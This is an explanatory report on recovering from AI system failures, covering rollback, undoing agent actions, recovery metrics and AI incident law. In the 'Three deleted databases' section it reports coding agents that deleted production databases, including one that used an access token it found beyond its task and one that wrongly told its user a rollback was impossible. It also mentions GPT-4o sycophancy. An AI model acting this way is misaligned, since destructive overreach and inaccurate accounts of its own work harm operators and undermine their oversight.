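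A model still needs testing after a rollback. The previous version may only be one in which nobody had noticed a problem, although people often treat it as a "known good state", a phrase that also appears in the European standard on AI security. OpenAI had never had a release test for sycophancy, so when it restored the earlier GPT-4o, it had no test result showing that this version was free of it. Its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The evidence for the old version was that people had used it without an outcry, which is much weaker evidence than a test.

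Restoring an old version can also remove protection that the system needs. If Sangfor went back from its latest filter to its March 2026 version, its score on one type of political misinformation would fall from 99 to 22. Its scores on the other five threats for which Ming and colleagues give figures would fall too, though on role-play prompts mainly because it would block harmless requests again. An earlier model might also have to work with newer prompts, tools and documents that nobody has tested it with. If the fault is in the documents, as in the call-centre example, changing the model will not fix it. Operators should therefore save the whole combination of weights, prompts, settings and data sources, together with the test results that justify trusting it and the date of those results.

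Restoring a trustworthy earlier state gives an operator time to remove the cause of an incident, but does not remove it. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in April 2025, the causes remained. They included a training signal, a set of tests that shared its bias, and a release decision that gave too little weight to the testers' doubts. If OpenAI had stopped there, its next update could have failed in the same way. An operator can reasonably declare the service restored when a tested version is running again, but it should keep the incident open until it has changed whatever produced the fault and tested that change.

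## Undoing what an AI agent has already done

An AI agent uses tools to edit files, change databases, send messages and spend money, and restoring the agent to an earlier version reverses none of this. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which is the text and information it is working from, and whatever it has changed in the outside world. An operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point because it is only data, but can restore the outside world only in part. If the operator restores only the context, to a point before the agent emailed a customer, the agent has no record of an email that the customer has already read.

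Researchers have mostly worked on restoring an agent's own memory and state, which is easier than reversing its effects on outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27, and even fewer had a way to undo outside effects such as payments. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, lets a user restore an agent's whole long-term memory by asking in ordinary language, but does not undo changes to other companies' services.

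### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the things agents do by what it takes to recover from them. Three of their classes matter most here:

- An action is reversible if someone can put the earlier state back exactly. An agent rewrites a private document, and the operator has a copy.
- An action is compensable if a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost. An agent books the wrong hotel, and the operator cancels for a small fee.
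- An action is irreversible if no later action can recall it or make up for it. An agent emails a patient's medical record to a stranger.

They add one class for actions with no effect, such as reading a file, and another for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort.

An action counts as reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A company that accidentally publishes its unreleased accounts for ten minutes meets the first two conditions but not the third.

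The same action can fall into different classes depending on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain form field came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

The classes also do not measure harm. A bank can unfreeze a customer's account in seconds, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

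Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible, or about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's own model classified each call separately, and about half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are easier to undo than in most work. The tools available to agents look riskier. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings put 115 of 536 tools in the irreversible class, or 57% of the tools that change anything. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Many of the differences depended on who might have seen the result and who could perform the recovery, so a rating means little without those assumptions.

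### How undo works

The simplest method is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the file, database or machine that the operator saved before the agent started. But this can also erase changes that other people have made since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a second writer changed a different paragraph after the agent's edit, and restoring the snapshot erased the second writer's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

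A transaction log records the old and new value of each change, so an operator can reverse one change and leave the rest. If an agent changed a price from £20 to £2, the reversal should restore £20 only if the price is still £2. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, such conditional reversals worked even when someone had later edited other rows, and did nothing when someone had edited the same row. The database's built-in rollback command could not undo the changes because the agent's tool had already made each one final.

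Staged commits delay the point at which an agent's changes become final. The agent writes them to a copy or a waiting list, a program or a person checks them, and they then take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this to agents that work with data. It treats each cycle of exploring, executing and validating as one unit, and the agent retries, up to a limit, if the checks find errors or signs of low confidence. Some of those checks rely on a language model reflecting on its own work, so a confidently wrong agent might pass them. A grace period on deletions is a simple form of staging, in which the system keeps the data for a day or two before removing them.

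Staging is harder when a task runs across several companies' systems, because no single database can commit all the steps together. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an answer called the saga, a long task made up of short steps that take effect immediately, each with a compensating action. If an agent arranging a trip buys a flight, reserves a hotel and then cannot find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, perhaps leaving the traveller with a cancellation fee. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 system called SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if a step fails.

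One weakness of SagaLLM is that the language model writes its compensating actions. A more general limit, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes for a similar system called Planarian, is that compensating actions have to exist and succeed. If a hotel refuses to cancel a booking, for example, the saga stays only partly undone.

An irreversible action needs a safeguard before the agent takes it, usually a pause for a person to approve it. Before the agent makes a call, *POLAR* automates part of this check by working out how the call could be reversed and rejecting it if it scores too low.

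Asking for approval uses up people's attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under a policy that asks before any action that is compensable or harder to undo, and before any call that could send out data the agent has read. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The policy would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule of asking before every write would have paused 18. The policy would have missed the other 11 if it did not treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

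The policy would also have asked 1,904 questions in 1,209 ordinary runs. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. A replay cannot show whether people would have answered well, but Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Frequent questions probably make people more likely to do this, which is a good reason to make as many actions as possible reversible and ask only about the rest.

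### Agents that undo their own repairs

STRATUS, a 2025 system that IBM researchers helped build, uses several of these methods to repair cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each attempt and adds every action to a stack during it. It then checks a single measure of how severe the problem is. If the attempt has made things worse, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack, last one first, returning the system to the checkpoint.

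*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from undoing failed attempts, since a second attempt is much safer if no effects of the first remain. However, the guarantee covers only harm that the severity measure captures, and that measure might not change if a repair quietly deleted old records. Both benchmarks also concern cloud operations, where an agent can often return to a previous configuration, so the result is weak evidence about agents that write to customers or move money.

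Restoring an agent can itself cause an incident. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint that predates the payment. It has no record of paying, so it may pay again or reuse a one-time approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes several 2026 works on this problem, including ACRFence, which keeps a separate log of irreversible effects and checks it whenever an agent restarts. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together, and keeps a memory of failed attempts for the agent to learn from. This works well for files on a test machine, but a payment that the supplier has already banked still needs a separate log.

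### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, during a code freeze, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live production database of the software investor Jason Lemkin and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway, and in a post of 18 July that LatestLY (2025) reproduced, he wrote that Replit "was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and improving its rollback system. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. An operator should check with the database or its host what is recoverable, rather than rely on the agent that caused the loss.

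The second case is better documented. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing the platform behind his online courses on 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. That file was on his old laptop, and without it Terraform began building everything again. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old file across, and the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not stop it.

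At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the network, the servers, a database holding two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Grigorev paid Amazon Web Services, his cloud host, for faster support. Its staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He no longer lets agents run his Terraform commands, and he now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it.

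The third case affected far more people. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that on Friday 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to make a single call to PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. Within nine seconds, that call had deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume.

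The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning drivers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying for accounts that were missing from the restored database. On 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Some work would still have remained, because a database from Friday could not contain what the firms had entered over the weekend.

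Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had used the API, which deleted immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote that the same 48 hours now apply to both, and that Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

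Grigorev and Crane both got their data back through their cloud hosts, after every backup they could see had disappeared or turned out to be months old. For them this was luck, and not everyone is so lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported deletion of a finished season and months of work.

### An example: 400 refunds, 60 of them wrong

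Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. One afternoon it issues 400 refunds of £50 each before an employee stops it, and 60 of them turn out to be wrong. For each refund, the agent sent the money, marked the order as refunded, cancelled any unshipped goods, and emailed the customer.

Restoring last night's database would make things worse. All 400 orders would go back to their old status, including the 340 that the agent handled correctly, and the day's new orders would be lost. The money would still be gone. If the agent then started work again, it would find 340 valid requests that appeared unpaid, and it could pay out another £17,000.

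The shop should keep its current database and use the payment company's records and the agent's log to pick out the 60. It then has three kinds of work:

- The backup can supply the correct status, stock count and notes for the 60 orders, which staff or a script copy across one order at a time. If a bad instruction caused the errors, the backup also has the earlier instructions.
- The shop has to reclaim or write off £3,000. Suppose the payment company can still cancel 15 of the refunds. The shop must write to the other 45 customers, and if 30 of them repay, it loses £750 and a good deal of staff time. Ten of the 60 still wanted their goods, so the shop has to offer to send them again, perhaps with a voucher.
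- Nobody can undo the 60 emails, a present that arrives after the birthday, or the overdraft fee of a customer who spent the money before the shop asked for it back.

Staging the refunds would have made most of this error reversible. If the shop had held them in batches of 50 and a member of staff had checked ten from each batch, the first check would have had about an 80% chance of finding at least one wrong refund, assuming the errors were spread evenly, before any money for that batch left the shop.

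### Redress for the people affected

The shop's refund service would meet the narrow definition of resilience in TR 24028 as soon as a corrected agent was running, even if nobody had written to the ten customers without their goods. This gap is more serious for a lender, because replacing a faulty credit model doesn't help the applicants it wrongly turned down unless the lender reopens their files.

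Recovery should include correcting the wrong decisions and telling the people affected, because the operator has the records and those people often do not know that anything went wrong. Disputes about compensation can follow separately. Claims can take years, and a service that could not count as recovered until the last one closed would have no useful recovery date.

European data protection law comes closest to requiring organisations to undo what an AI agent has done. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. People can demand a correction, and the organisation must normally pass it on to anyone it has given the data to. If an organisation leaves a decision with legal or similarly serious effects entirely to a machine, the person affected can generally ask for human intervention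 and contest the outcome. People harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. These rules would help a customer whom an agent had wrongly marked as a fraudster, but not one whose present arrived late.

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and to inform deployers, but it does not require anyone to reopen decisions the system has already made. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which may help them challenge those decisions under other laws. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI goes further in principle by requiring countries that ratify it to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework includes telling affected communities about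 incidents and errors.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, only individuals can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, and only for data that they do not use professionally. A business in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts. According to the directive's preamble, losing data need not be a material loss if the victim can get it back at no cost, for example from a backup, so a provider that can restore its customers' data may owe them less.

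## How fast is prompt, and from what moment

PocketOS had its data back about three days after an agent deleted it. That would be quick for an archive of old invoices, but it was far too slow for a booking system whose customers' drivers turned up the next morning. Anyone who promises prompt recovery has to decide how much time is acceptable and when to start counting. With AI, the choice of starting point can change the measured recovery time by weeks, because a model can give bad answers long before anyone notices.

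### The usual measures

Operators usually record three times for each incident:

- Time to detect runs from the onset of the fault until a monitor or a person notices it.
- Time to contain runs from onset until the fault stops doing further harm.
- Time to restore runs from onset until the service is back in an acceptable state that somebody has checked.

Operators also set recovery targets in advance. The recovery time objective is the longest time the operator plans for a service to be down after an incident. The recovery point objective is the most data loss the operator can tolerate, measured in time. A firm that can tolerate losing at most an hour of records has to back them up at least every hour. For a model, the rough equivalent is the age of the last version whose test results justify trusting it, since rolling back to that version loses every improvement made since.

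Availability combines how often a service fails with how long each repair takes:

availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + repair time)

A service that runs for 999 hours between failures and then takes an hour to repair is 99.9% available, or down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Halving the repair time improves availability about as much as halving the number of failures, but availability calculated this way doesn't account for wrong answers.

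People who use the same names for these measures often start the clock at different moments. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study of incidents at Microsoft, measures the time to mitigate a fault from its onset. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) measures the time to resolve one from when the provider announces that it is investigating. If a provider takes a day to notice a fault, immediately announces that it is investigating, and fixes the fault an hour later, the first method gives 25 hours and the second gives one.

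### Three faults that nobody could find

Silent degradation is the kind of failure these measures handle worst, because nobody can calculate the time to restore until someone has worked out when the trouble began. Anthropic described such a case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Three separate faults in the systems that run its Claude models overlapped in August and September 2025:

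| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Deployed 4 September; in place on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rolled back 2 September |
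| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes dropped the likeliest next word from consideration | Rolled back 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

At first the routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users saw nothing unusual, but a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably keep returning to it. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

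The time to restore depends on which dates one picks. Anthropic deployed the routing fix 30 days after the fault began, but six days after it became widespread. The rollout was complete on Anthropic's own platform 42 days after the fault began, and on Amazon's after 44. Anthropic told users in a status-page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved the fault on 9 September, a week before it completed the rollout on its own platform. A company that wanted to look prompt could truthfully quote six days, but the users whom the fault hit first waited at least 30 days for a fix.

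Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try it, and then releases it to a small group of users. These checks missed the faults. The benchmarks did not pick up the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests, whose scores vary more between runs than a small fault would change them. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

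The compiler bug shows how a repair can expose another fault. In December 2024 Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution, which seems right when a rollback is easy and nobody can rule the fault out.

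Some degradations are shorter. Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic status* that an earlier fault affected two other Claude models for 56.5 hours.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. Those measures seem to have been meant for the servers that run the model, but Claude Code's decline the following spring came from the software around the model, and the company's tests again failed to show the problem. Anthropic's staff were using a slightly different product from its customers. The company later explained that an internal experiment and a change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning had happened to suppress the worst bug in most staff sessions. The bug also got through several human and automated code reviews, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause.

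For users, promptness also depends on how soon somebody tells them what is wrong. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, during which users assumed the problem was their own. "Silence" is a little harsh, since a notice in the product had explained the first of the three changes, a lower default for reasoning effort. The criticism is fair about the other two, because developers who know that a tool is currently unreliable can check its work more carefully or use another one.

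### What an hour of delay costs

An assistant handles 10,000 requests an hour, and a fault makes it answer 200 of them (2%) wrongly. The operator takes 6 hours to detect the fault, an hour to decide what to do, and half an hour to switch the assistant off. Engineers then need 3 hours to repair the fault and 4 to check the repair.

The assistant gives wrong answers for 7.5 hours, which makes 1,500 of them, and is then down for 7 hours. The effect of working faster depends on which stage gets faster:

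| Change | Wrong answers before containment | Hours of downtime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 7 |
| Detection takes 3 hours instead of 6 | 900 | 7 |
| Repair takes 1.5 hours instead of 3 | 1,500 | 5.5 |
| No checking after the repair | 1,500 | 3 |
| Half an hour's rollback to a trusted version instead of switching off | 1,500 | 0 |

Halving the detection time prevents 600 wrong answers, while faster repair only brings the service back sooner, because the assistant is already off. A recovery time objective covers only the right-hand column. An operator that manages its staff by that objective will push them to repair faster and check less, and if the repair has not worked, the assistant will go back to giving 200 wrong answers an hour.

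The example also shows that switching the assistant off can be the wrong decision. During the 7 hours of downtime it would have answered 70,000 requests, about 1,400 of them wrongly, so the operator gives up 49 good answers for every bad one it prevents. This is sensible if the assistant advises on drug doses, but probably not if it suggests recipes, where a warning to users might be enough. A rollback avoids this choice, which is one reason to keep a tested earlier version ready to run.

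Detection is slow because models make mistakes even when nothing is wrong. If this assistant normally gets 5% of its answers wrong and a fault raises that to 7%, staff would have to grade about 1,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, under the usual statistical standard for limiting false alarms. Doing that within 6 hours would mean grading about 170 answers an hour. Doing it within 3 hours would mean grading about 340 an hour, still only about 3.4% of the traffic. Smaller faults require much more grading. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, and made every one of those answers wrong, the same test would need about 6,000 graded answers.

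### How long recovery takes in practice

The longest public record comes from providers' status pages. Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident published through August 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities. The data covered eight services and just over 500 incident reports. They measured each incident from the first "investigating" notice, or from the earliest notice of any kind if there was none, to "resolved".

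The median incident lasted about an hour, from 0.77 hours for Anthropic's API to 1.32 hours for ChatGPT. The averages were 2 to 4 hours because a few incidents lasted much longer. At all three companies, more than 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day. ChatGPT's incidents began about four days apart on average.

Chu and colleagues split each incident into investigating, repairing and checking, and found that checking took more than half of the total time for six of the eight services. They read this as a sign that providers are slow to deploy fixes, and recommend faster testing and deployment. It could equally mean that providers wait before declaring an incident resolved, as OpenAI did on 14 January 2026. If so, cutting the checking time would make recorded incidents shorter but might lead to more relapses.

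In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, a 2025 paper from inside Microsoft, Chen, Yan and colleagues compared the company's generative AI incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services. The AI incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate on average, at 1.12 units against 0.65. The units are arbitrary because company policy kept the researchers from publishing hours. The AI incidents took longer whatever kind of fix the engineers used.

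Poor detection is part of the explanation. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI services, compared with 13.7% in the other services, and engineers were quicker to mitigate the incidents that monitors found. False alarms made up 11.0% of the alarms that monitors raised for AI services and 3.8% for the others. The AI services also had fewer kinds of monitor, about 26 for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview at the time, so some of the gap may have closed since.

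Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs models for customers. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and more than about 49 in May. They blame manual work, especially urgent code changes, which 28% of incidents needed. Rerouting traffic and restarting machines worked faster, but engineers used them in only about 13% of incidents.

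Microsoft's thirty-two hours is compatible with Chu's one hour, because the Microsoft figure leaves out minor incidents, counts from onset, and marks the slow end of the range instead of the middle. Microsoft also resolved 27 of the incidents during business hours, so some of them may have waited overnight or over a weekend. Still, the figure is evidence against assuming that AI services recover within an hour.

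Monitors caught about 74% of the 156 incidents before a customer reported them. That is a higher share than in the earlier study, although the two samples differ. But most of these incidents were easy to detect, since about three quarters produced a standard server error. By the study's breakdown, only about five came from settings that made a model produce invalid output. Either such faults are rare on that system, or most of them were never recorded as incidents.

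Figures from 2026 are more informative about how often services fail than about how fast they recover. The network-testing company Ookla counts user complaints. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, the company's data for a group of AI and cloud services show 6 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. More people used these services in 2026, so more could complain, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise is due to worse service.

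### What status pages cannot show

Status pages record when a provider noticed a problem, or at least when it announced one, and users may have noticed it earlier. On 10 April 2024 users began reporting trouble with ChatGPT around 17:30. OpenAI posted that it was investigating at 17:56, identified the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and closed the incident at 20:56. Chu and colleagues record this outage as exactly three hours, which leaves out nearly half an hour at the start. The end is uncertain too, because users' complaints fell sharply after the fix but before OpenAI closed the incident. Recovery can also be gradual, as it was after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed on the same day in September 2026, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

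Many entries contain too little detail to measure properly. About 12% of the reports that Chu and colleagues analysed had a single notice, posted after the problem was over, and only 6% explained the cause.

Published availability also makes services look more reliable, because providers commonly count a minute of partial outage, which affects only some users, as 0.3 of a minute. All 25 outages that Anthropic reported for its API in the period were partial, so 1,675 minutes of outage counted as 502, and the published average was 99.92% instead of about 99.72%. The gap between incident time and counted downtime is larger still for ChatGPT. Judging by the average length and spacing of its incidents, it had one open nearly 4% of the time, but its scaled downtime was only 0.34%. Neither figure is wrong, but the first measures how long incidents were open and the second measures downtime after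 the discount for partial outages.

A customer's own experience may not match any of these. OpenAI warns on its status page that it reports availability in aggregate across all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. A business that wants to know how quickly its AI supplier recovers has to log its own failed requests.

The most serious gap is in the quality of answers. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from providers, but argue that visible failures are hard to hide because users discuss them on social media. This argument is persuasive for outages but much weaker for silent degradation, in which each user sees a few odd answers and cannot tell whether others see them too. Anthropic's status page did not list the August 2025 routing error until more than a month after the fault began.

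### Four ways to set the limit

The simplest way to define "prompt" is to set a fixed time limit. One of the best-known examples applies to financial market infrastructures, which clear, settle and record payments and trades. Principles published in 2012 (the PFMI) by two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, together called CPMI-IOSCO, say that such an infrastructure should plan to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022) surveyed 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions about their readiness for cyberattacks. A small number had no plans that would meet the two-hour limit, and another small number had plans but admitted that these would fail under an extreme attack. Others might also miss the limit, because some that foresaw no difficulty may have imagined milder attacks. A significant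 majority did not test the integrity of their backup data after a major change to their systems.

CPMI-IOSCO has kept the two-hour goal. Its *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), a set of voluntary suggestions, covers how to identify the operations and data that an infrastructure needs in order to resume within that time. It gives separate advice on when resuming is safe, which is the harder question for AI. Two hours is enough to reroute traffic or restore a configuration, but not to retrain and test even a small model, since Sangfor's automated system needs 16 hours to update a filter. Any fixed limit for AI would therefore have to apply to containing the incident or restoring some acceptable service, not to repairing the model. A single limit also suits infrastructures better than AI products, because infrastructures do similar work and their failures spread through the same financial system.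 AI products vary too much for one limit, from recipe assistants to systems that read X-rays.

A firm that sets its own limit can fit it to the service. Most recovery time objectives are set this way, and so is the impact tolerance that UK regulators require of financial firms for their important services. One weakness is that a firm can choose a limit it already meets. Another, for AI, is that a limit in hours of downtime does not restrain a system that stays up and gives wrong answers. An operator can fix the second weakness by basing the limit on harm. If the operator of the assistant above decides that it can tolerate 500 wrong answers, it has 2.5 hours to detect the fault, decide and switch off. Its present detection time alone is more than twice that, so it needs to spend money on faster detection.

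The third way is to define "prompt" by what the speed has to achieve. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, required it to show, for models that needed stronger safeguards, that it would find and fix jailbreaks and similar attacks "promptly enough" to stop an attacker from getting what catastrophic misuse would require. The defender must finish before the attacker, so the time allowed depends on the attacker's speed. According to CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit, attackers who use AI can now find a weakness and build an attack on it in hours, whereas defenders' routines used to take days or weeks. A fixed three-day limit that made sense in 2023 may therefore be too long now.

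A company can't easily prove that its response is fast enough, because nobody can measure how long a capable attacker needs until one has tried. The company has to estimate that time, and it usually also judges whether its own response is fast enough. The standard also doesn't work when a single answer is enough to cause the harm, because any response would come too late and the company has to rely on prevention.

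The fourth way is open wording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to correct inaccurate data "without undue delay" and to be able to restore access to personal data "in a timely manner" after an incident. The AI Act requires corrective action "immediately". Such phrases cover situations their drafters did not foresee and let a regulator consider what was possible. But engineers cannot design a system to meet a limit as vague as "undue delay", and operators learn whether they were too slow only when a regulator or court decides, perhaps years later. For this reason, drafters often add an outer limit. Under the GDPR, organisations must notify the data protection authority of most personal data breaches without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of them.

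The most workable rule for an AI service would probably combine these. The purpose determines how much harm is too much, the firm converts that into hours for its own system, and an outsider checks the conversion. The hours should run from onset, even though the firm can calculate them only afterwards, because a limit that starts at detection leaves out the delay before detection, which does the most damage.

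### Deadlines for reporting, not for recovery

Legislators have put exact numbers into AI law, but nearly all of them are deadlines for telling the authorities about an incident:

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | The count starts when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (serious incidents with high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
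| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (serious incidents with the most advanced models) | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 (critical safety incidents) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
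| New York, RAISE Act (critical safety incidents) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The AI Act's time limits are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and may send an incomplete report first. The code of practice is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. From March 2027, UK financial regulators will require firms to report serious operational incidents in stages. Those rules cover any kind of operational failure, including serious failures of a bank's AI system.

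A company could meet every deadline in the table while its model went on misbehaving. Some of the same laws also require faults to be corrected, but don't say within how many hours or days. There are decent reasons to set deadlines for reports and not for repairs. A regulator can easily check whether a report arrived on time, whereas a hard deadline for repair could push a company to bring back a system it has not tested properly. Early reports also help other companies that may have the same fault.

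The starting points in the table matter more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. All four periods start from the company's knowledge. The Claude faults of 2025 would almost certainly not have counted as serious incidents, but their dates show the effect. If a 15-day period had begun on 31 August, when the routing error was at its worst, the report would have been due on 15 September, almost six weeks after the error first appeared. A deadline that runs from awareness also gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring, so it does not reward a company for looking harder.

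Short deadlines can also take people away from containing the fault. Those who understand it are often the ones who have to explain it to the authorities, and 24 hours after discovery they may still be trying to contain it. An incomplete first report is a sensible compromise if regulators accept one in practice.

The code of practice comes closest to addressing recovery. While a serious incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code sets no deadline for the recovery itself.

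## How laws and standards write the requirement

A law can require recovery without giving a number of hours. Current laws and standards use four forms of wording:

- an outcome, such as being resilient
- a design feature, such as a backup or a second copy in another data centre
- a process, usually a written plan, which the organisation may also have to test
- evidence, such as dated records of drills and real recoveries

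A company can meet a design rule with a backup that has the same fault as the original, and a process rule with a plan that nobody has looked at since it was filed. An outcome rule covers both problems, but an inspector can't easily check an outcome before an incident happens. A requirement to provide evidence is the most convincing form, but few laws or standards include one.

Two of the most specific texts are voluntary. ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, sets baseline security requirements for AI in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US AI Risk Management Framework, lists what an organisation should achieve.

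| Instrument | Whom it covers | Binding? | From | Does it require recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only by implication |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most advanced models | No, but it is a way to comply with the Act | August 2025 | Not by name |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | No | December 2025 | Requires a tested plan; recommends being able to restore a known good state |
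| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | No | 2023, now under revision | Yes, in general terms |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Yes | 1 January 2026 | No, only a response |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Yes | 1 January 2027 | No, only a response |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Providers of services to the public | Yes | 15 August 2023 | Partly |
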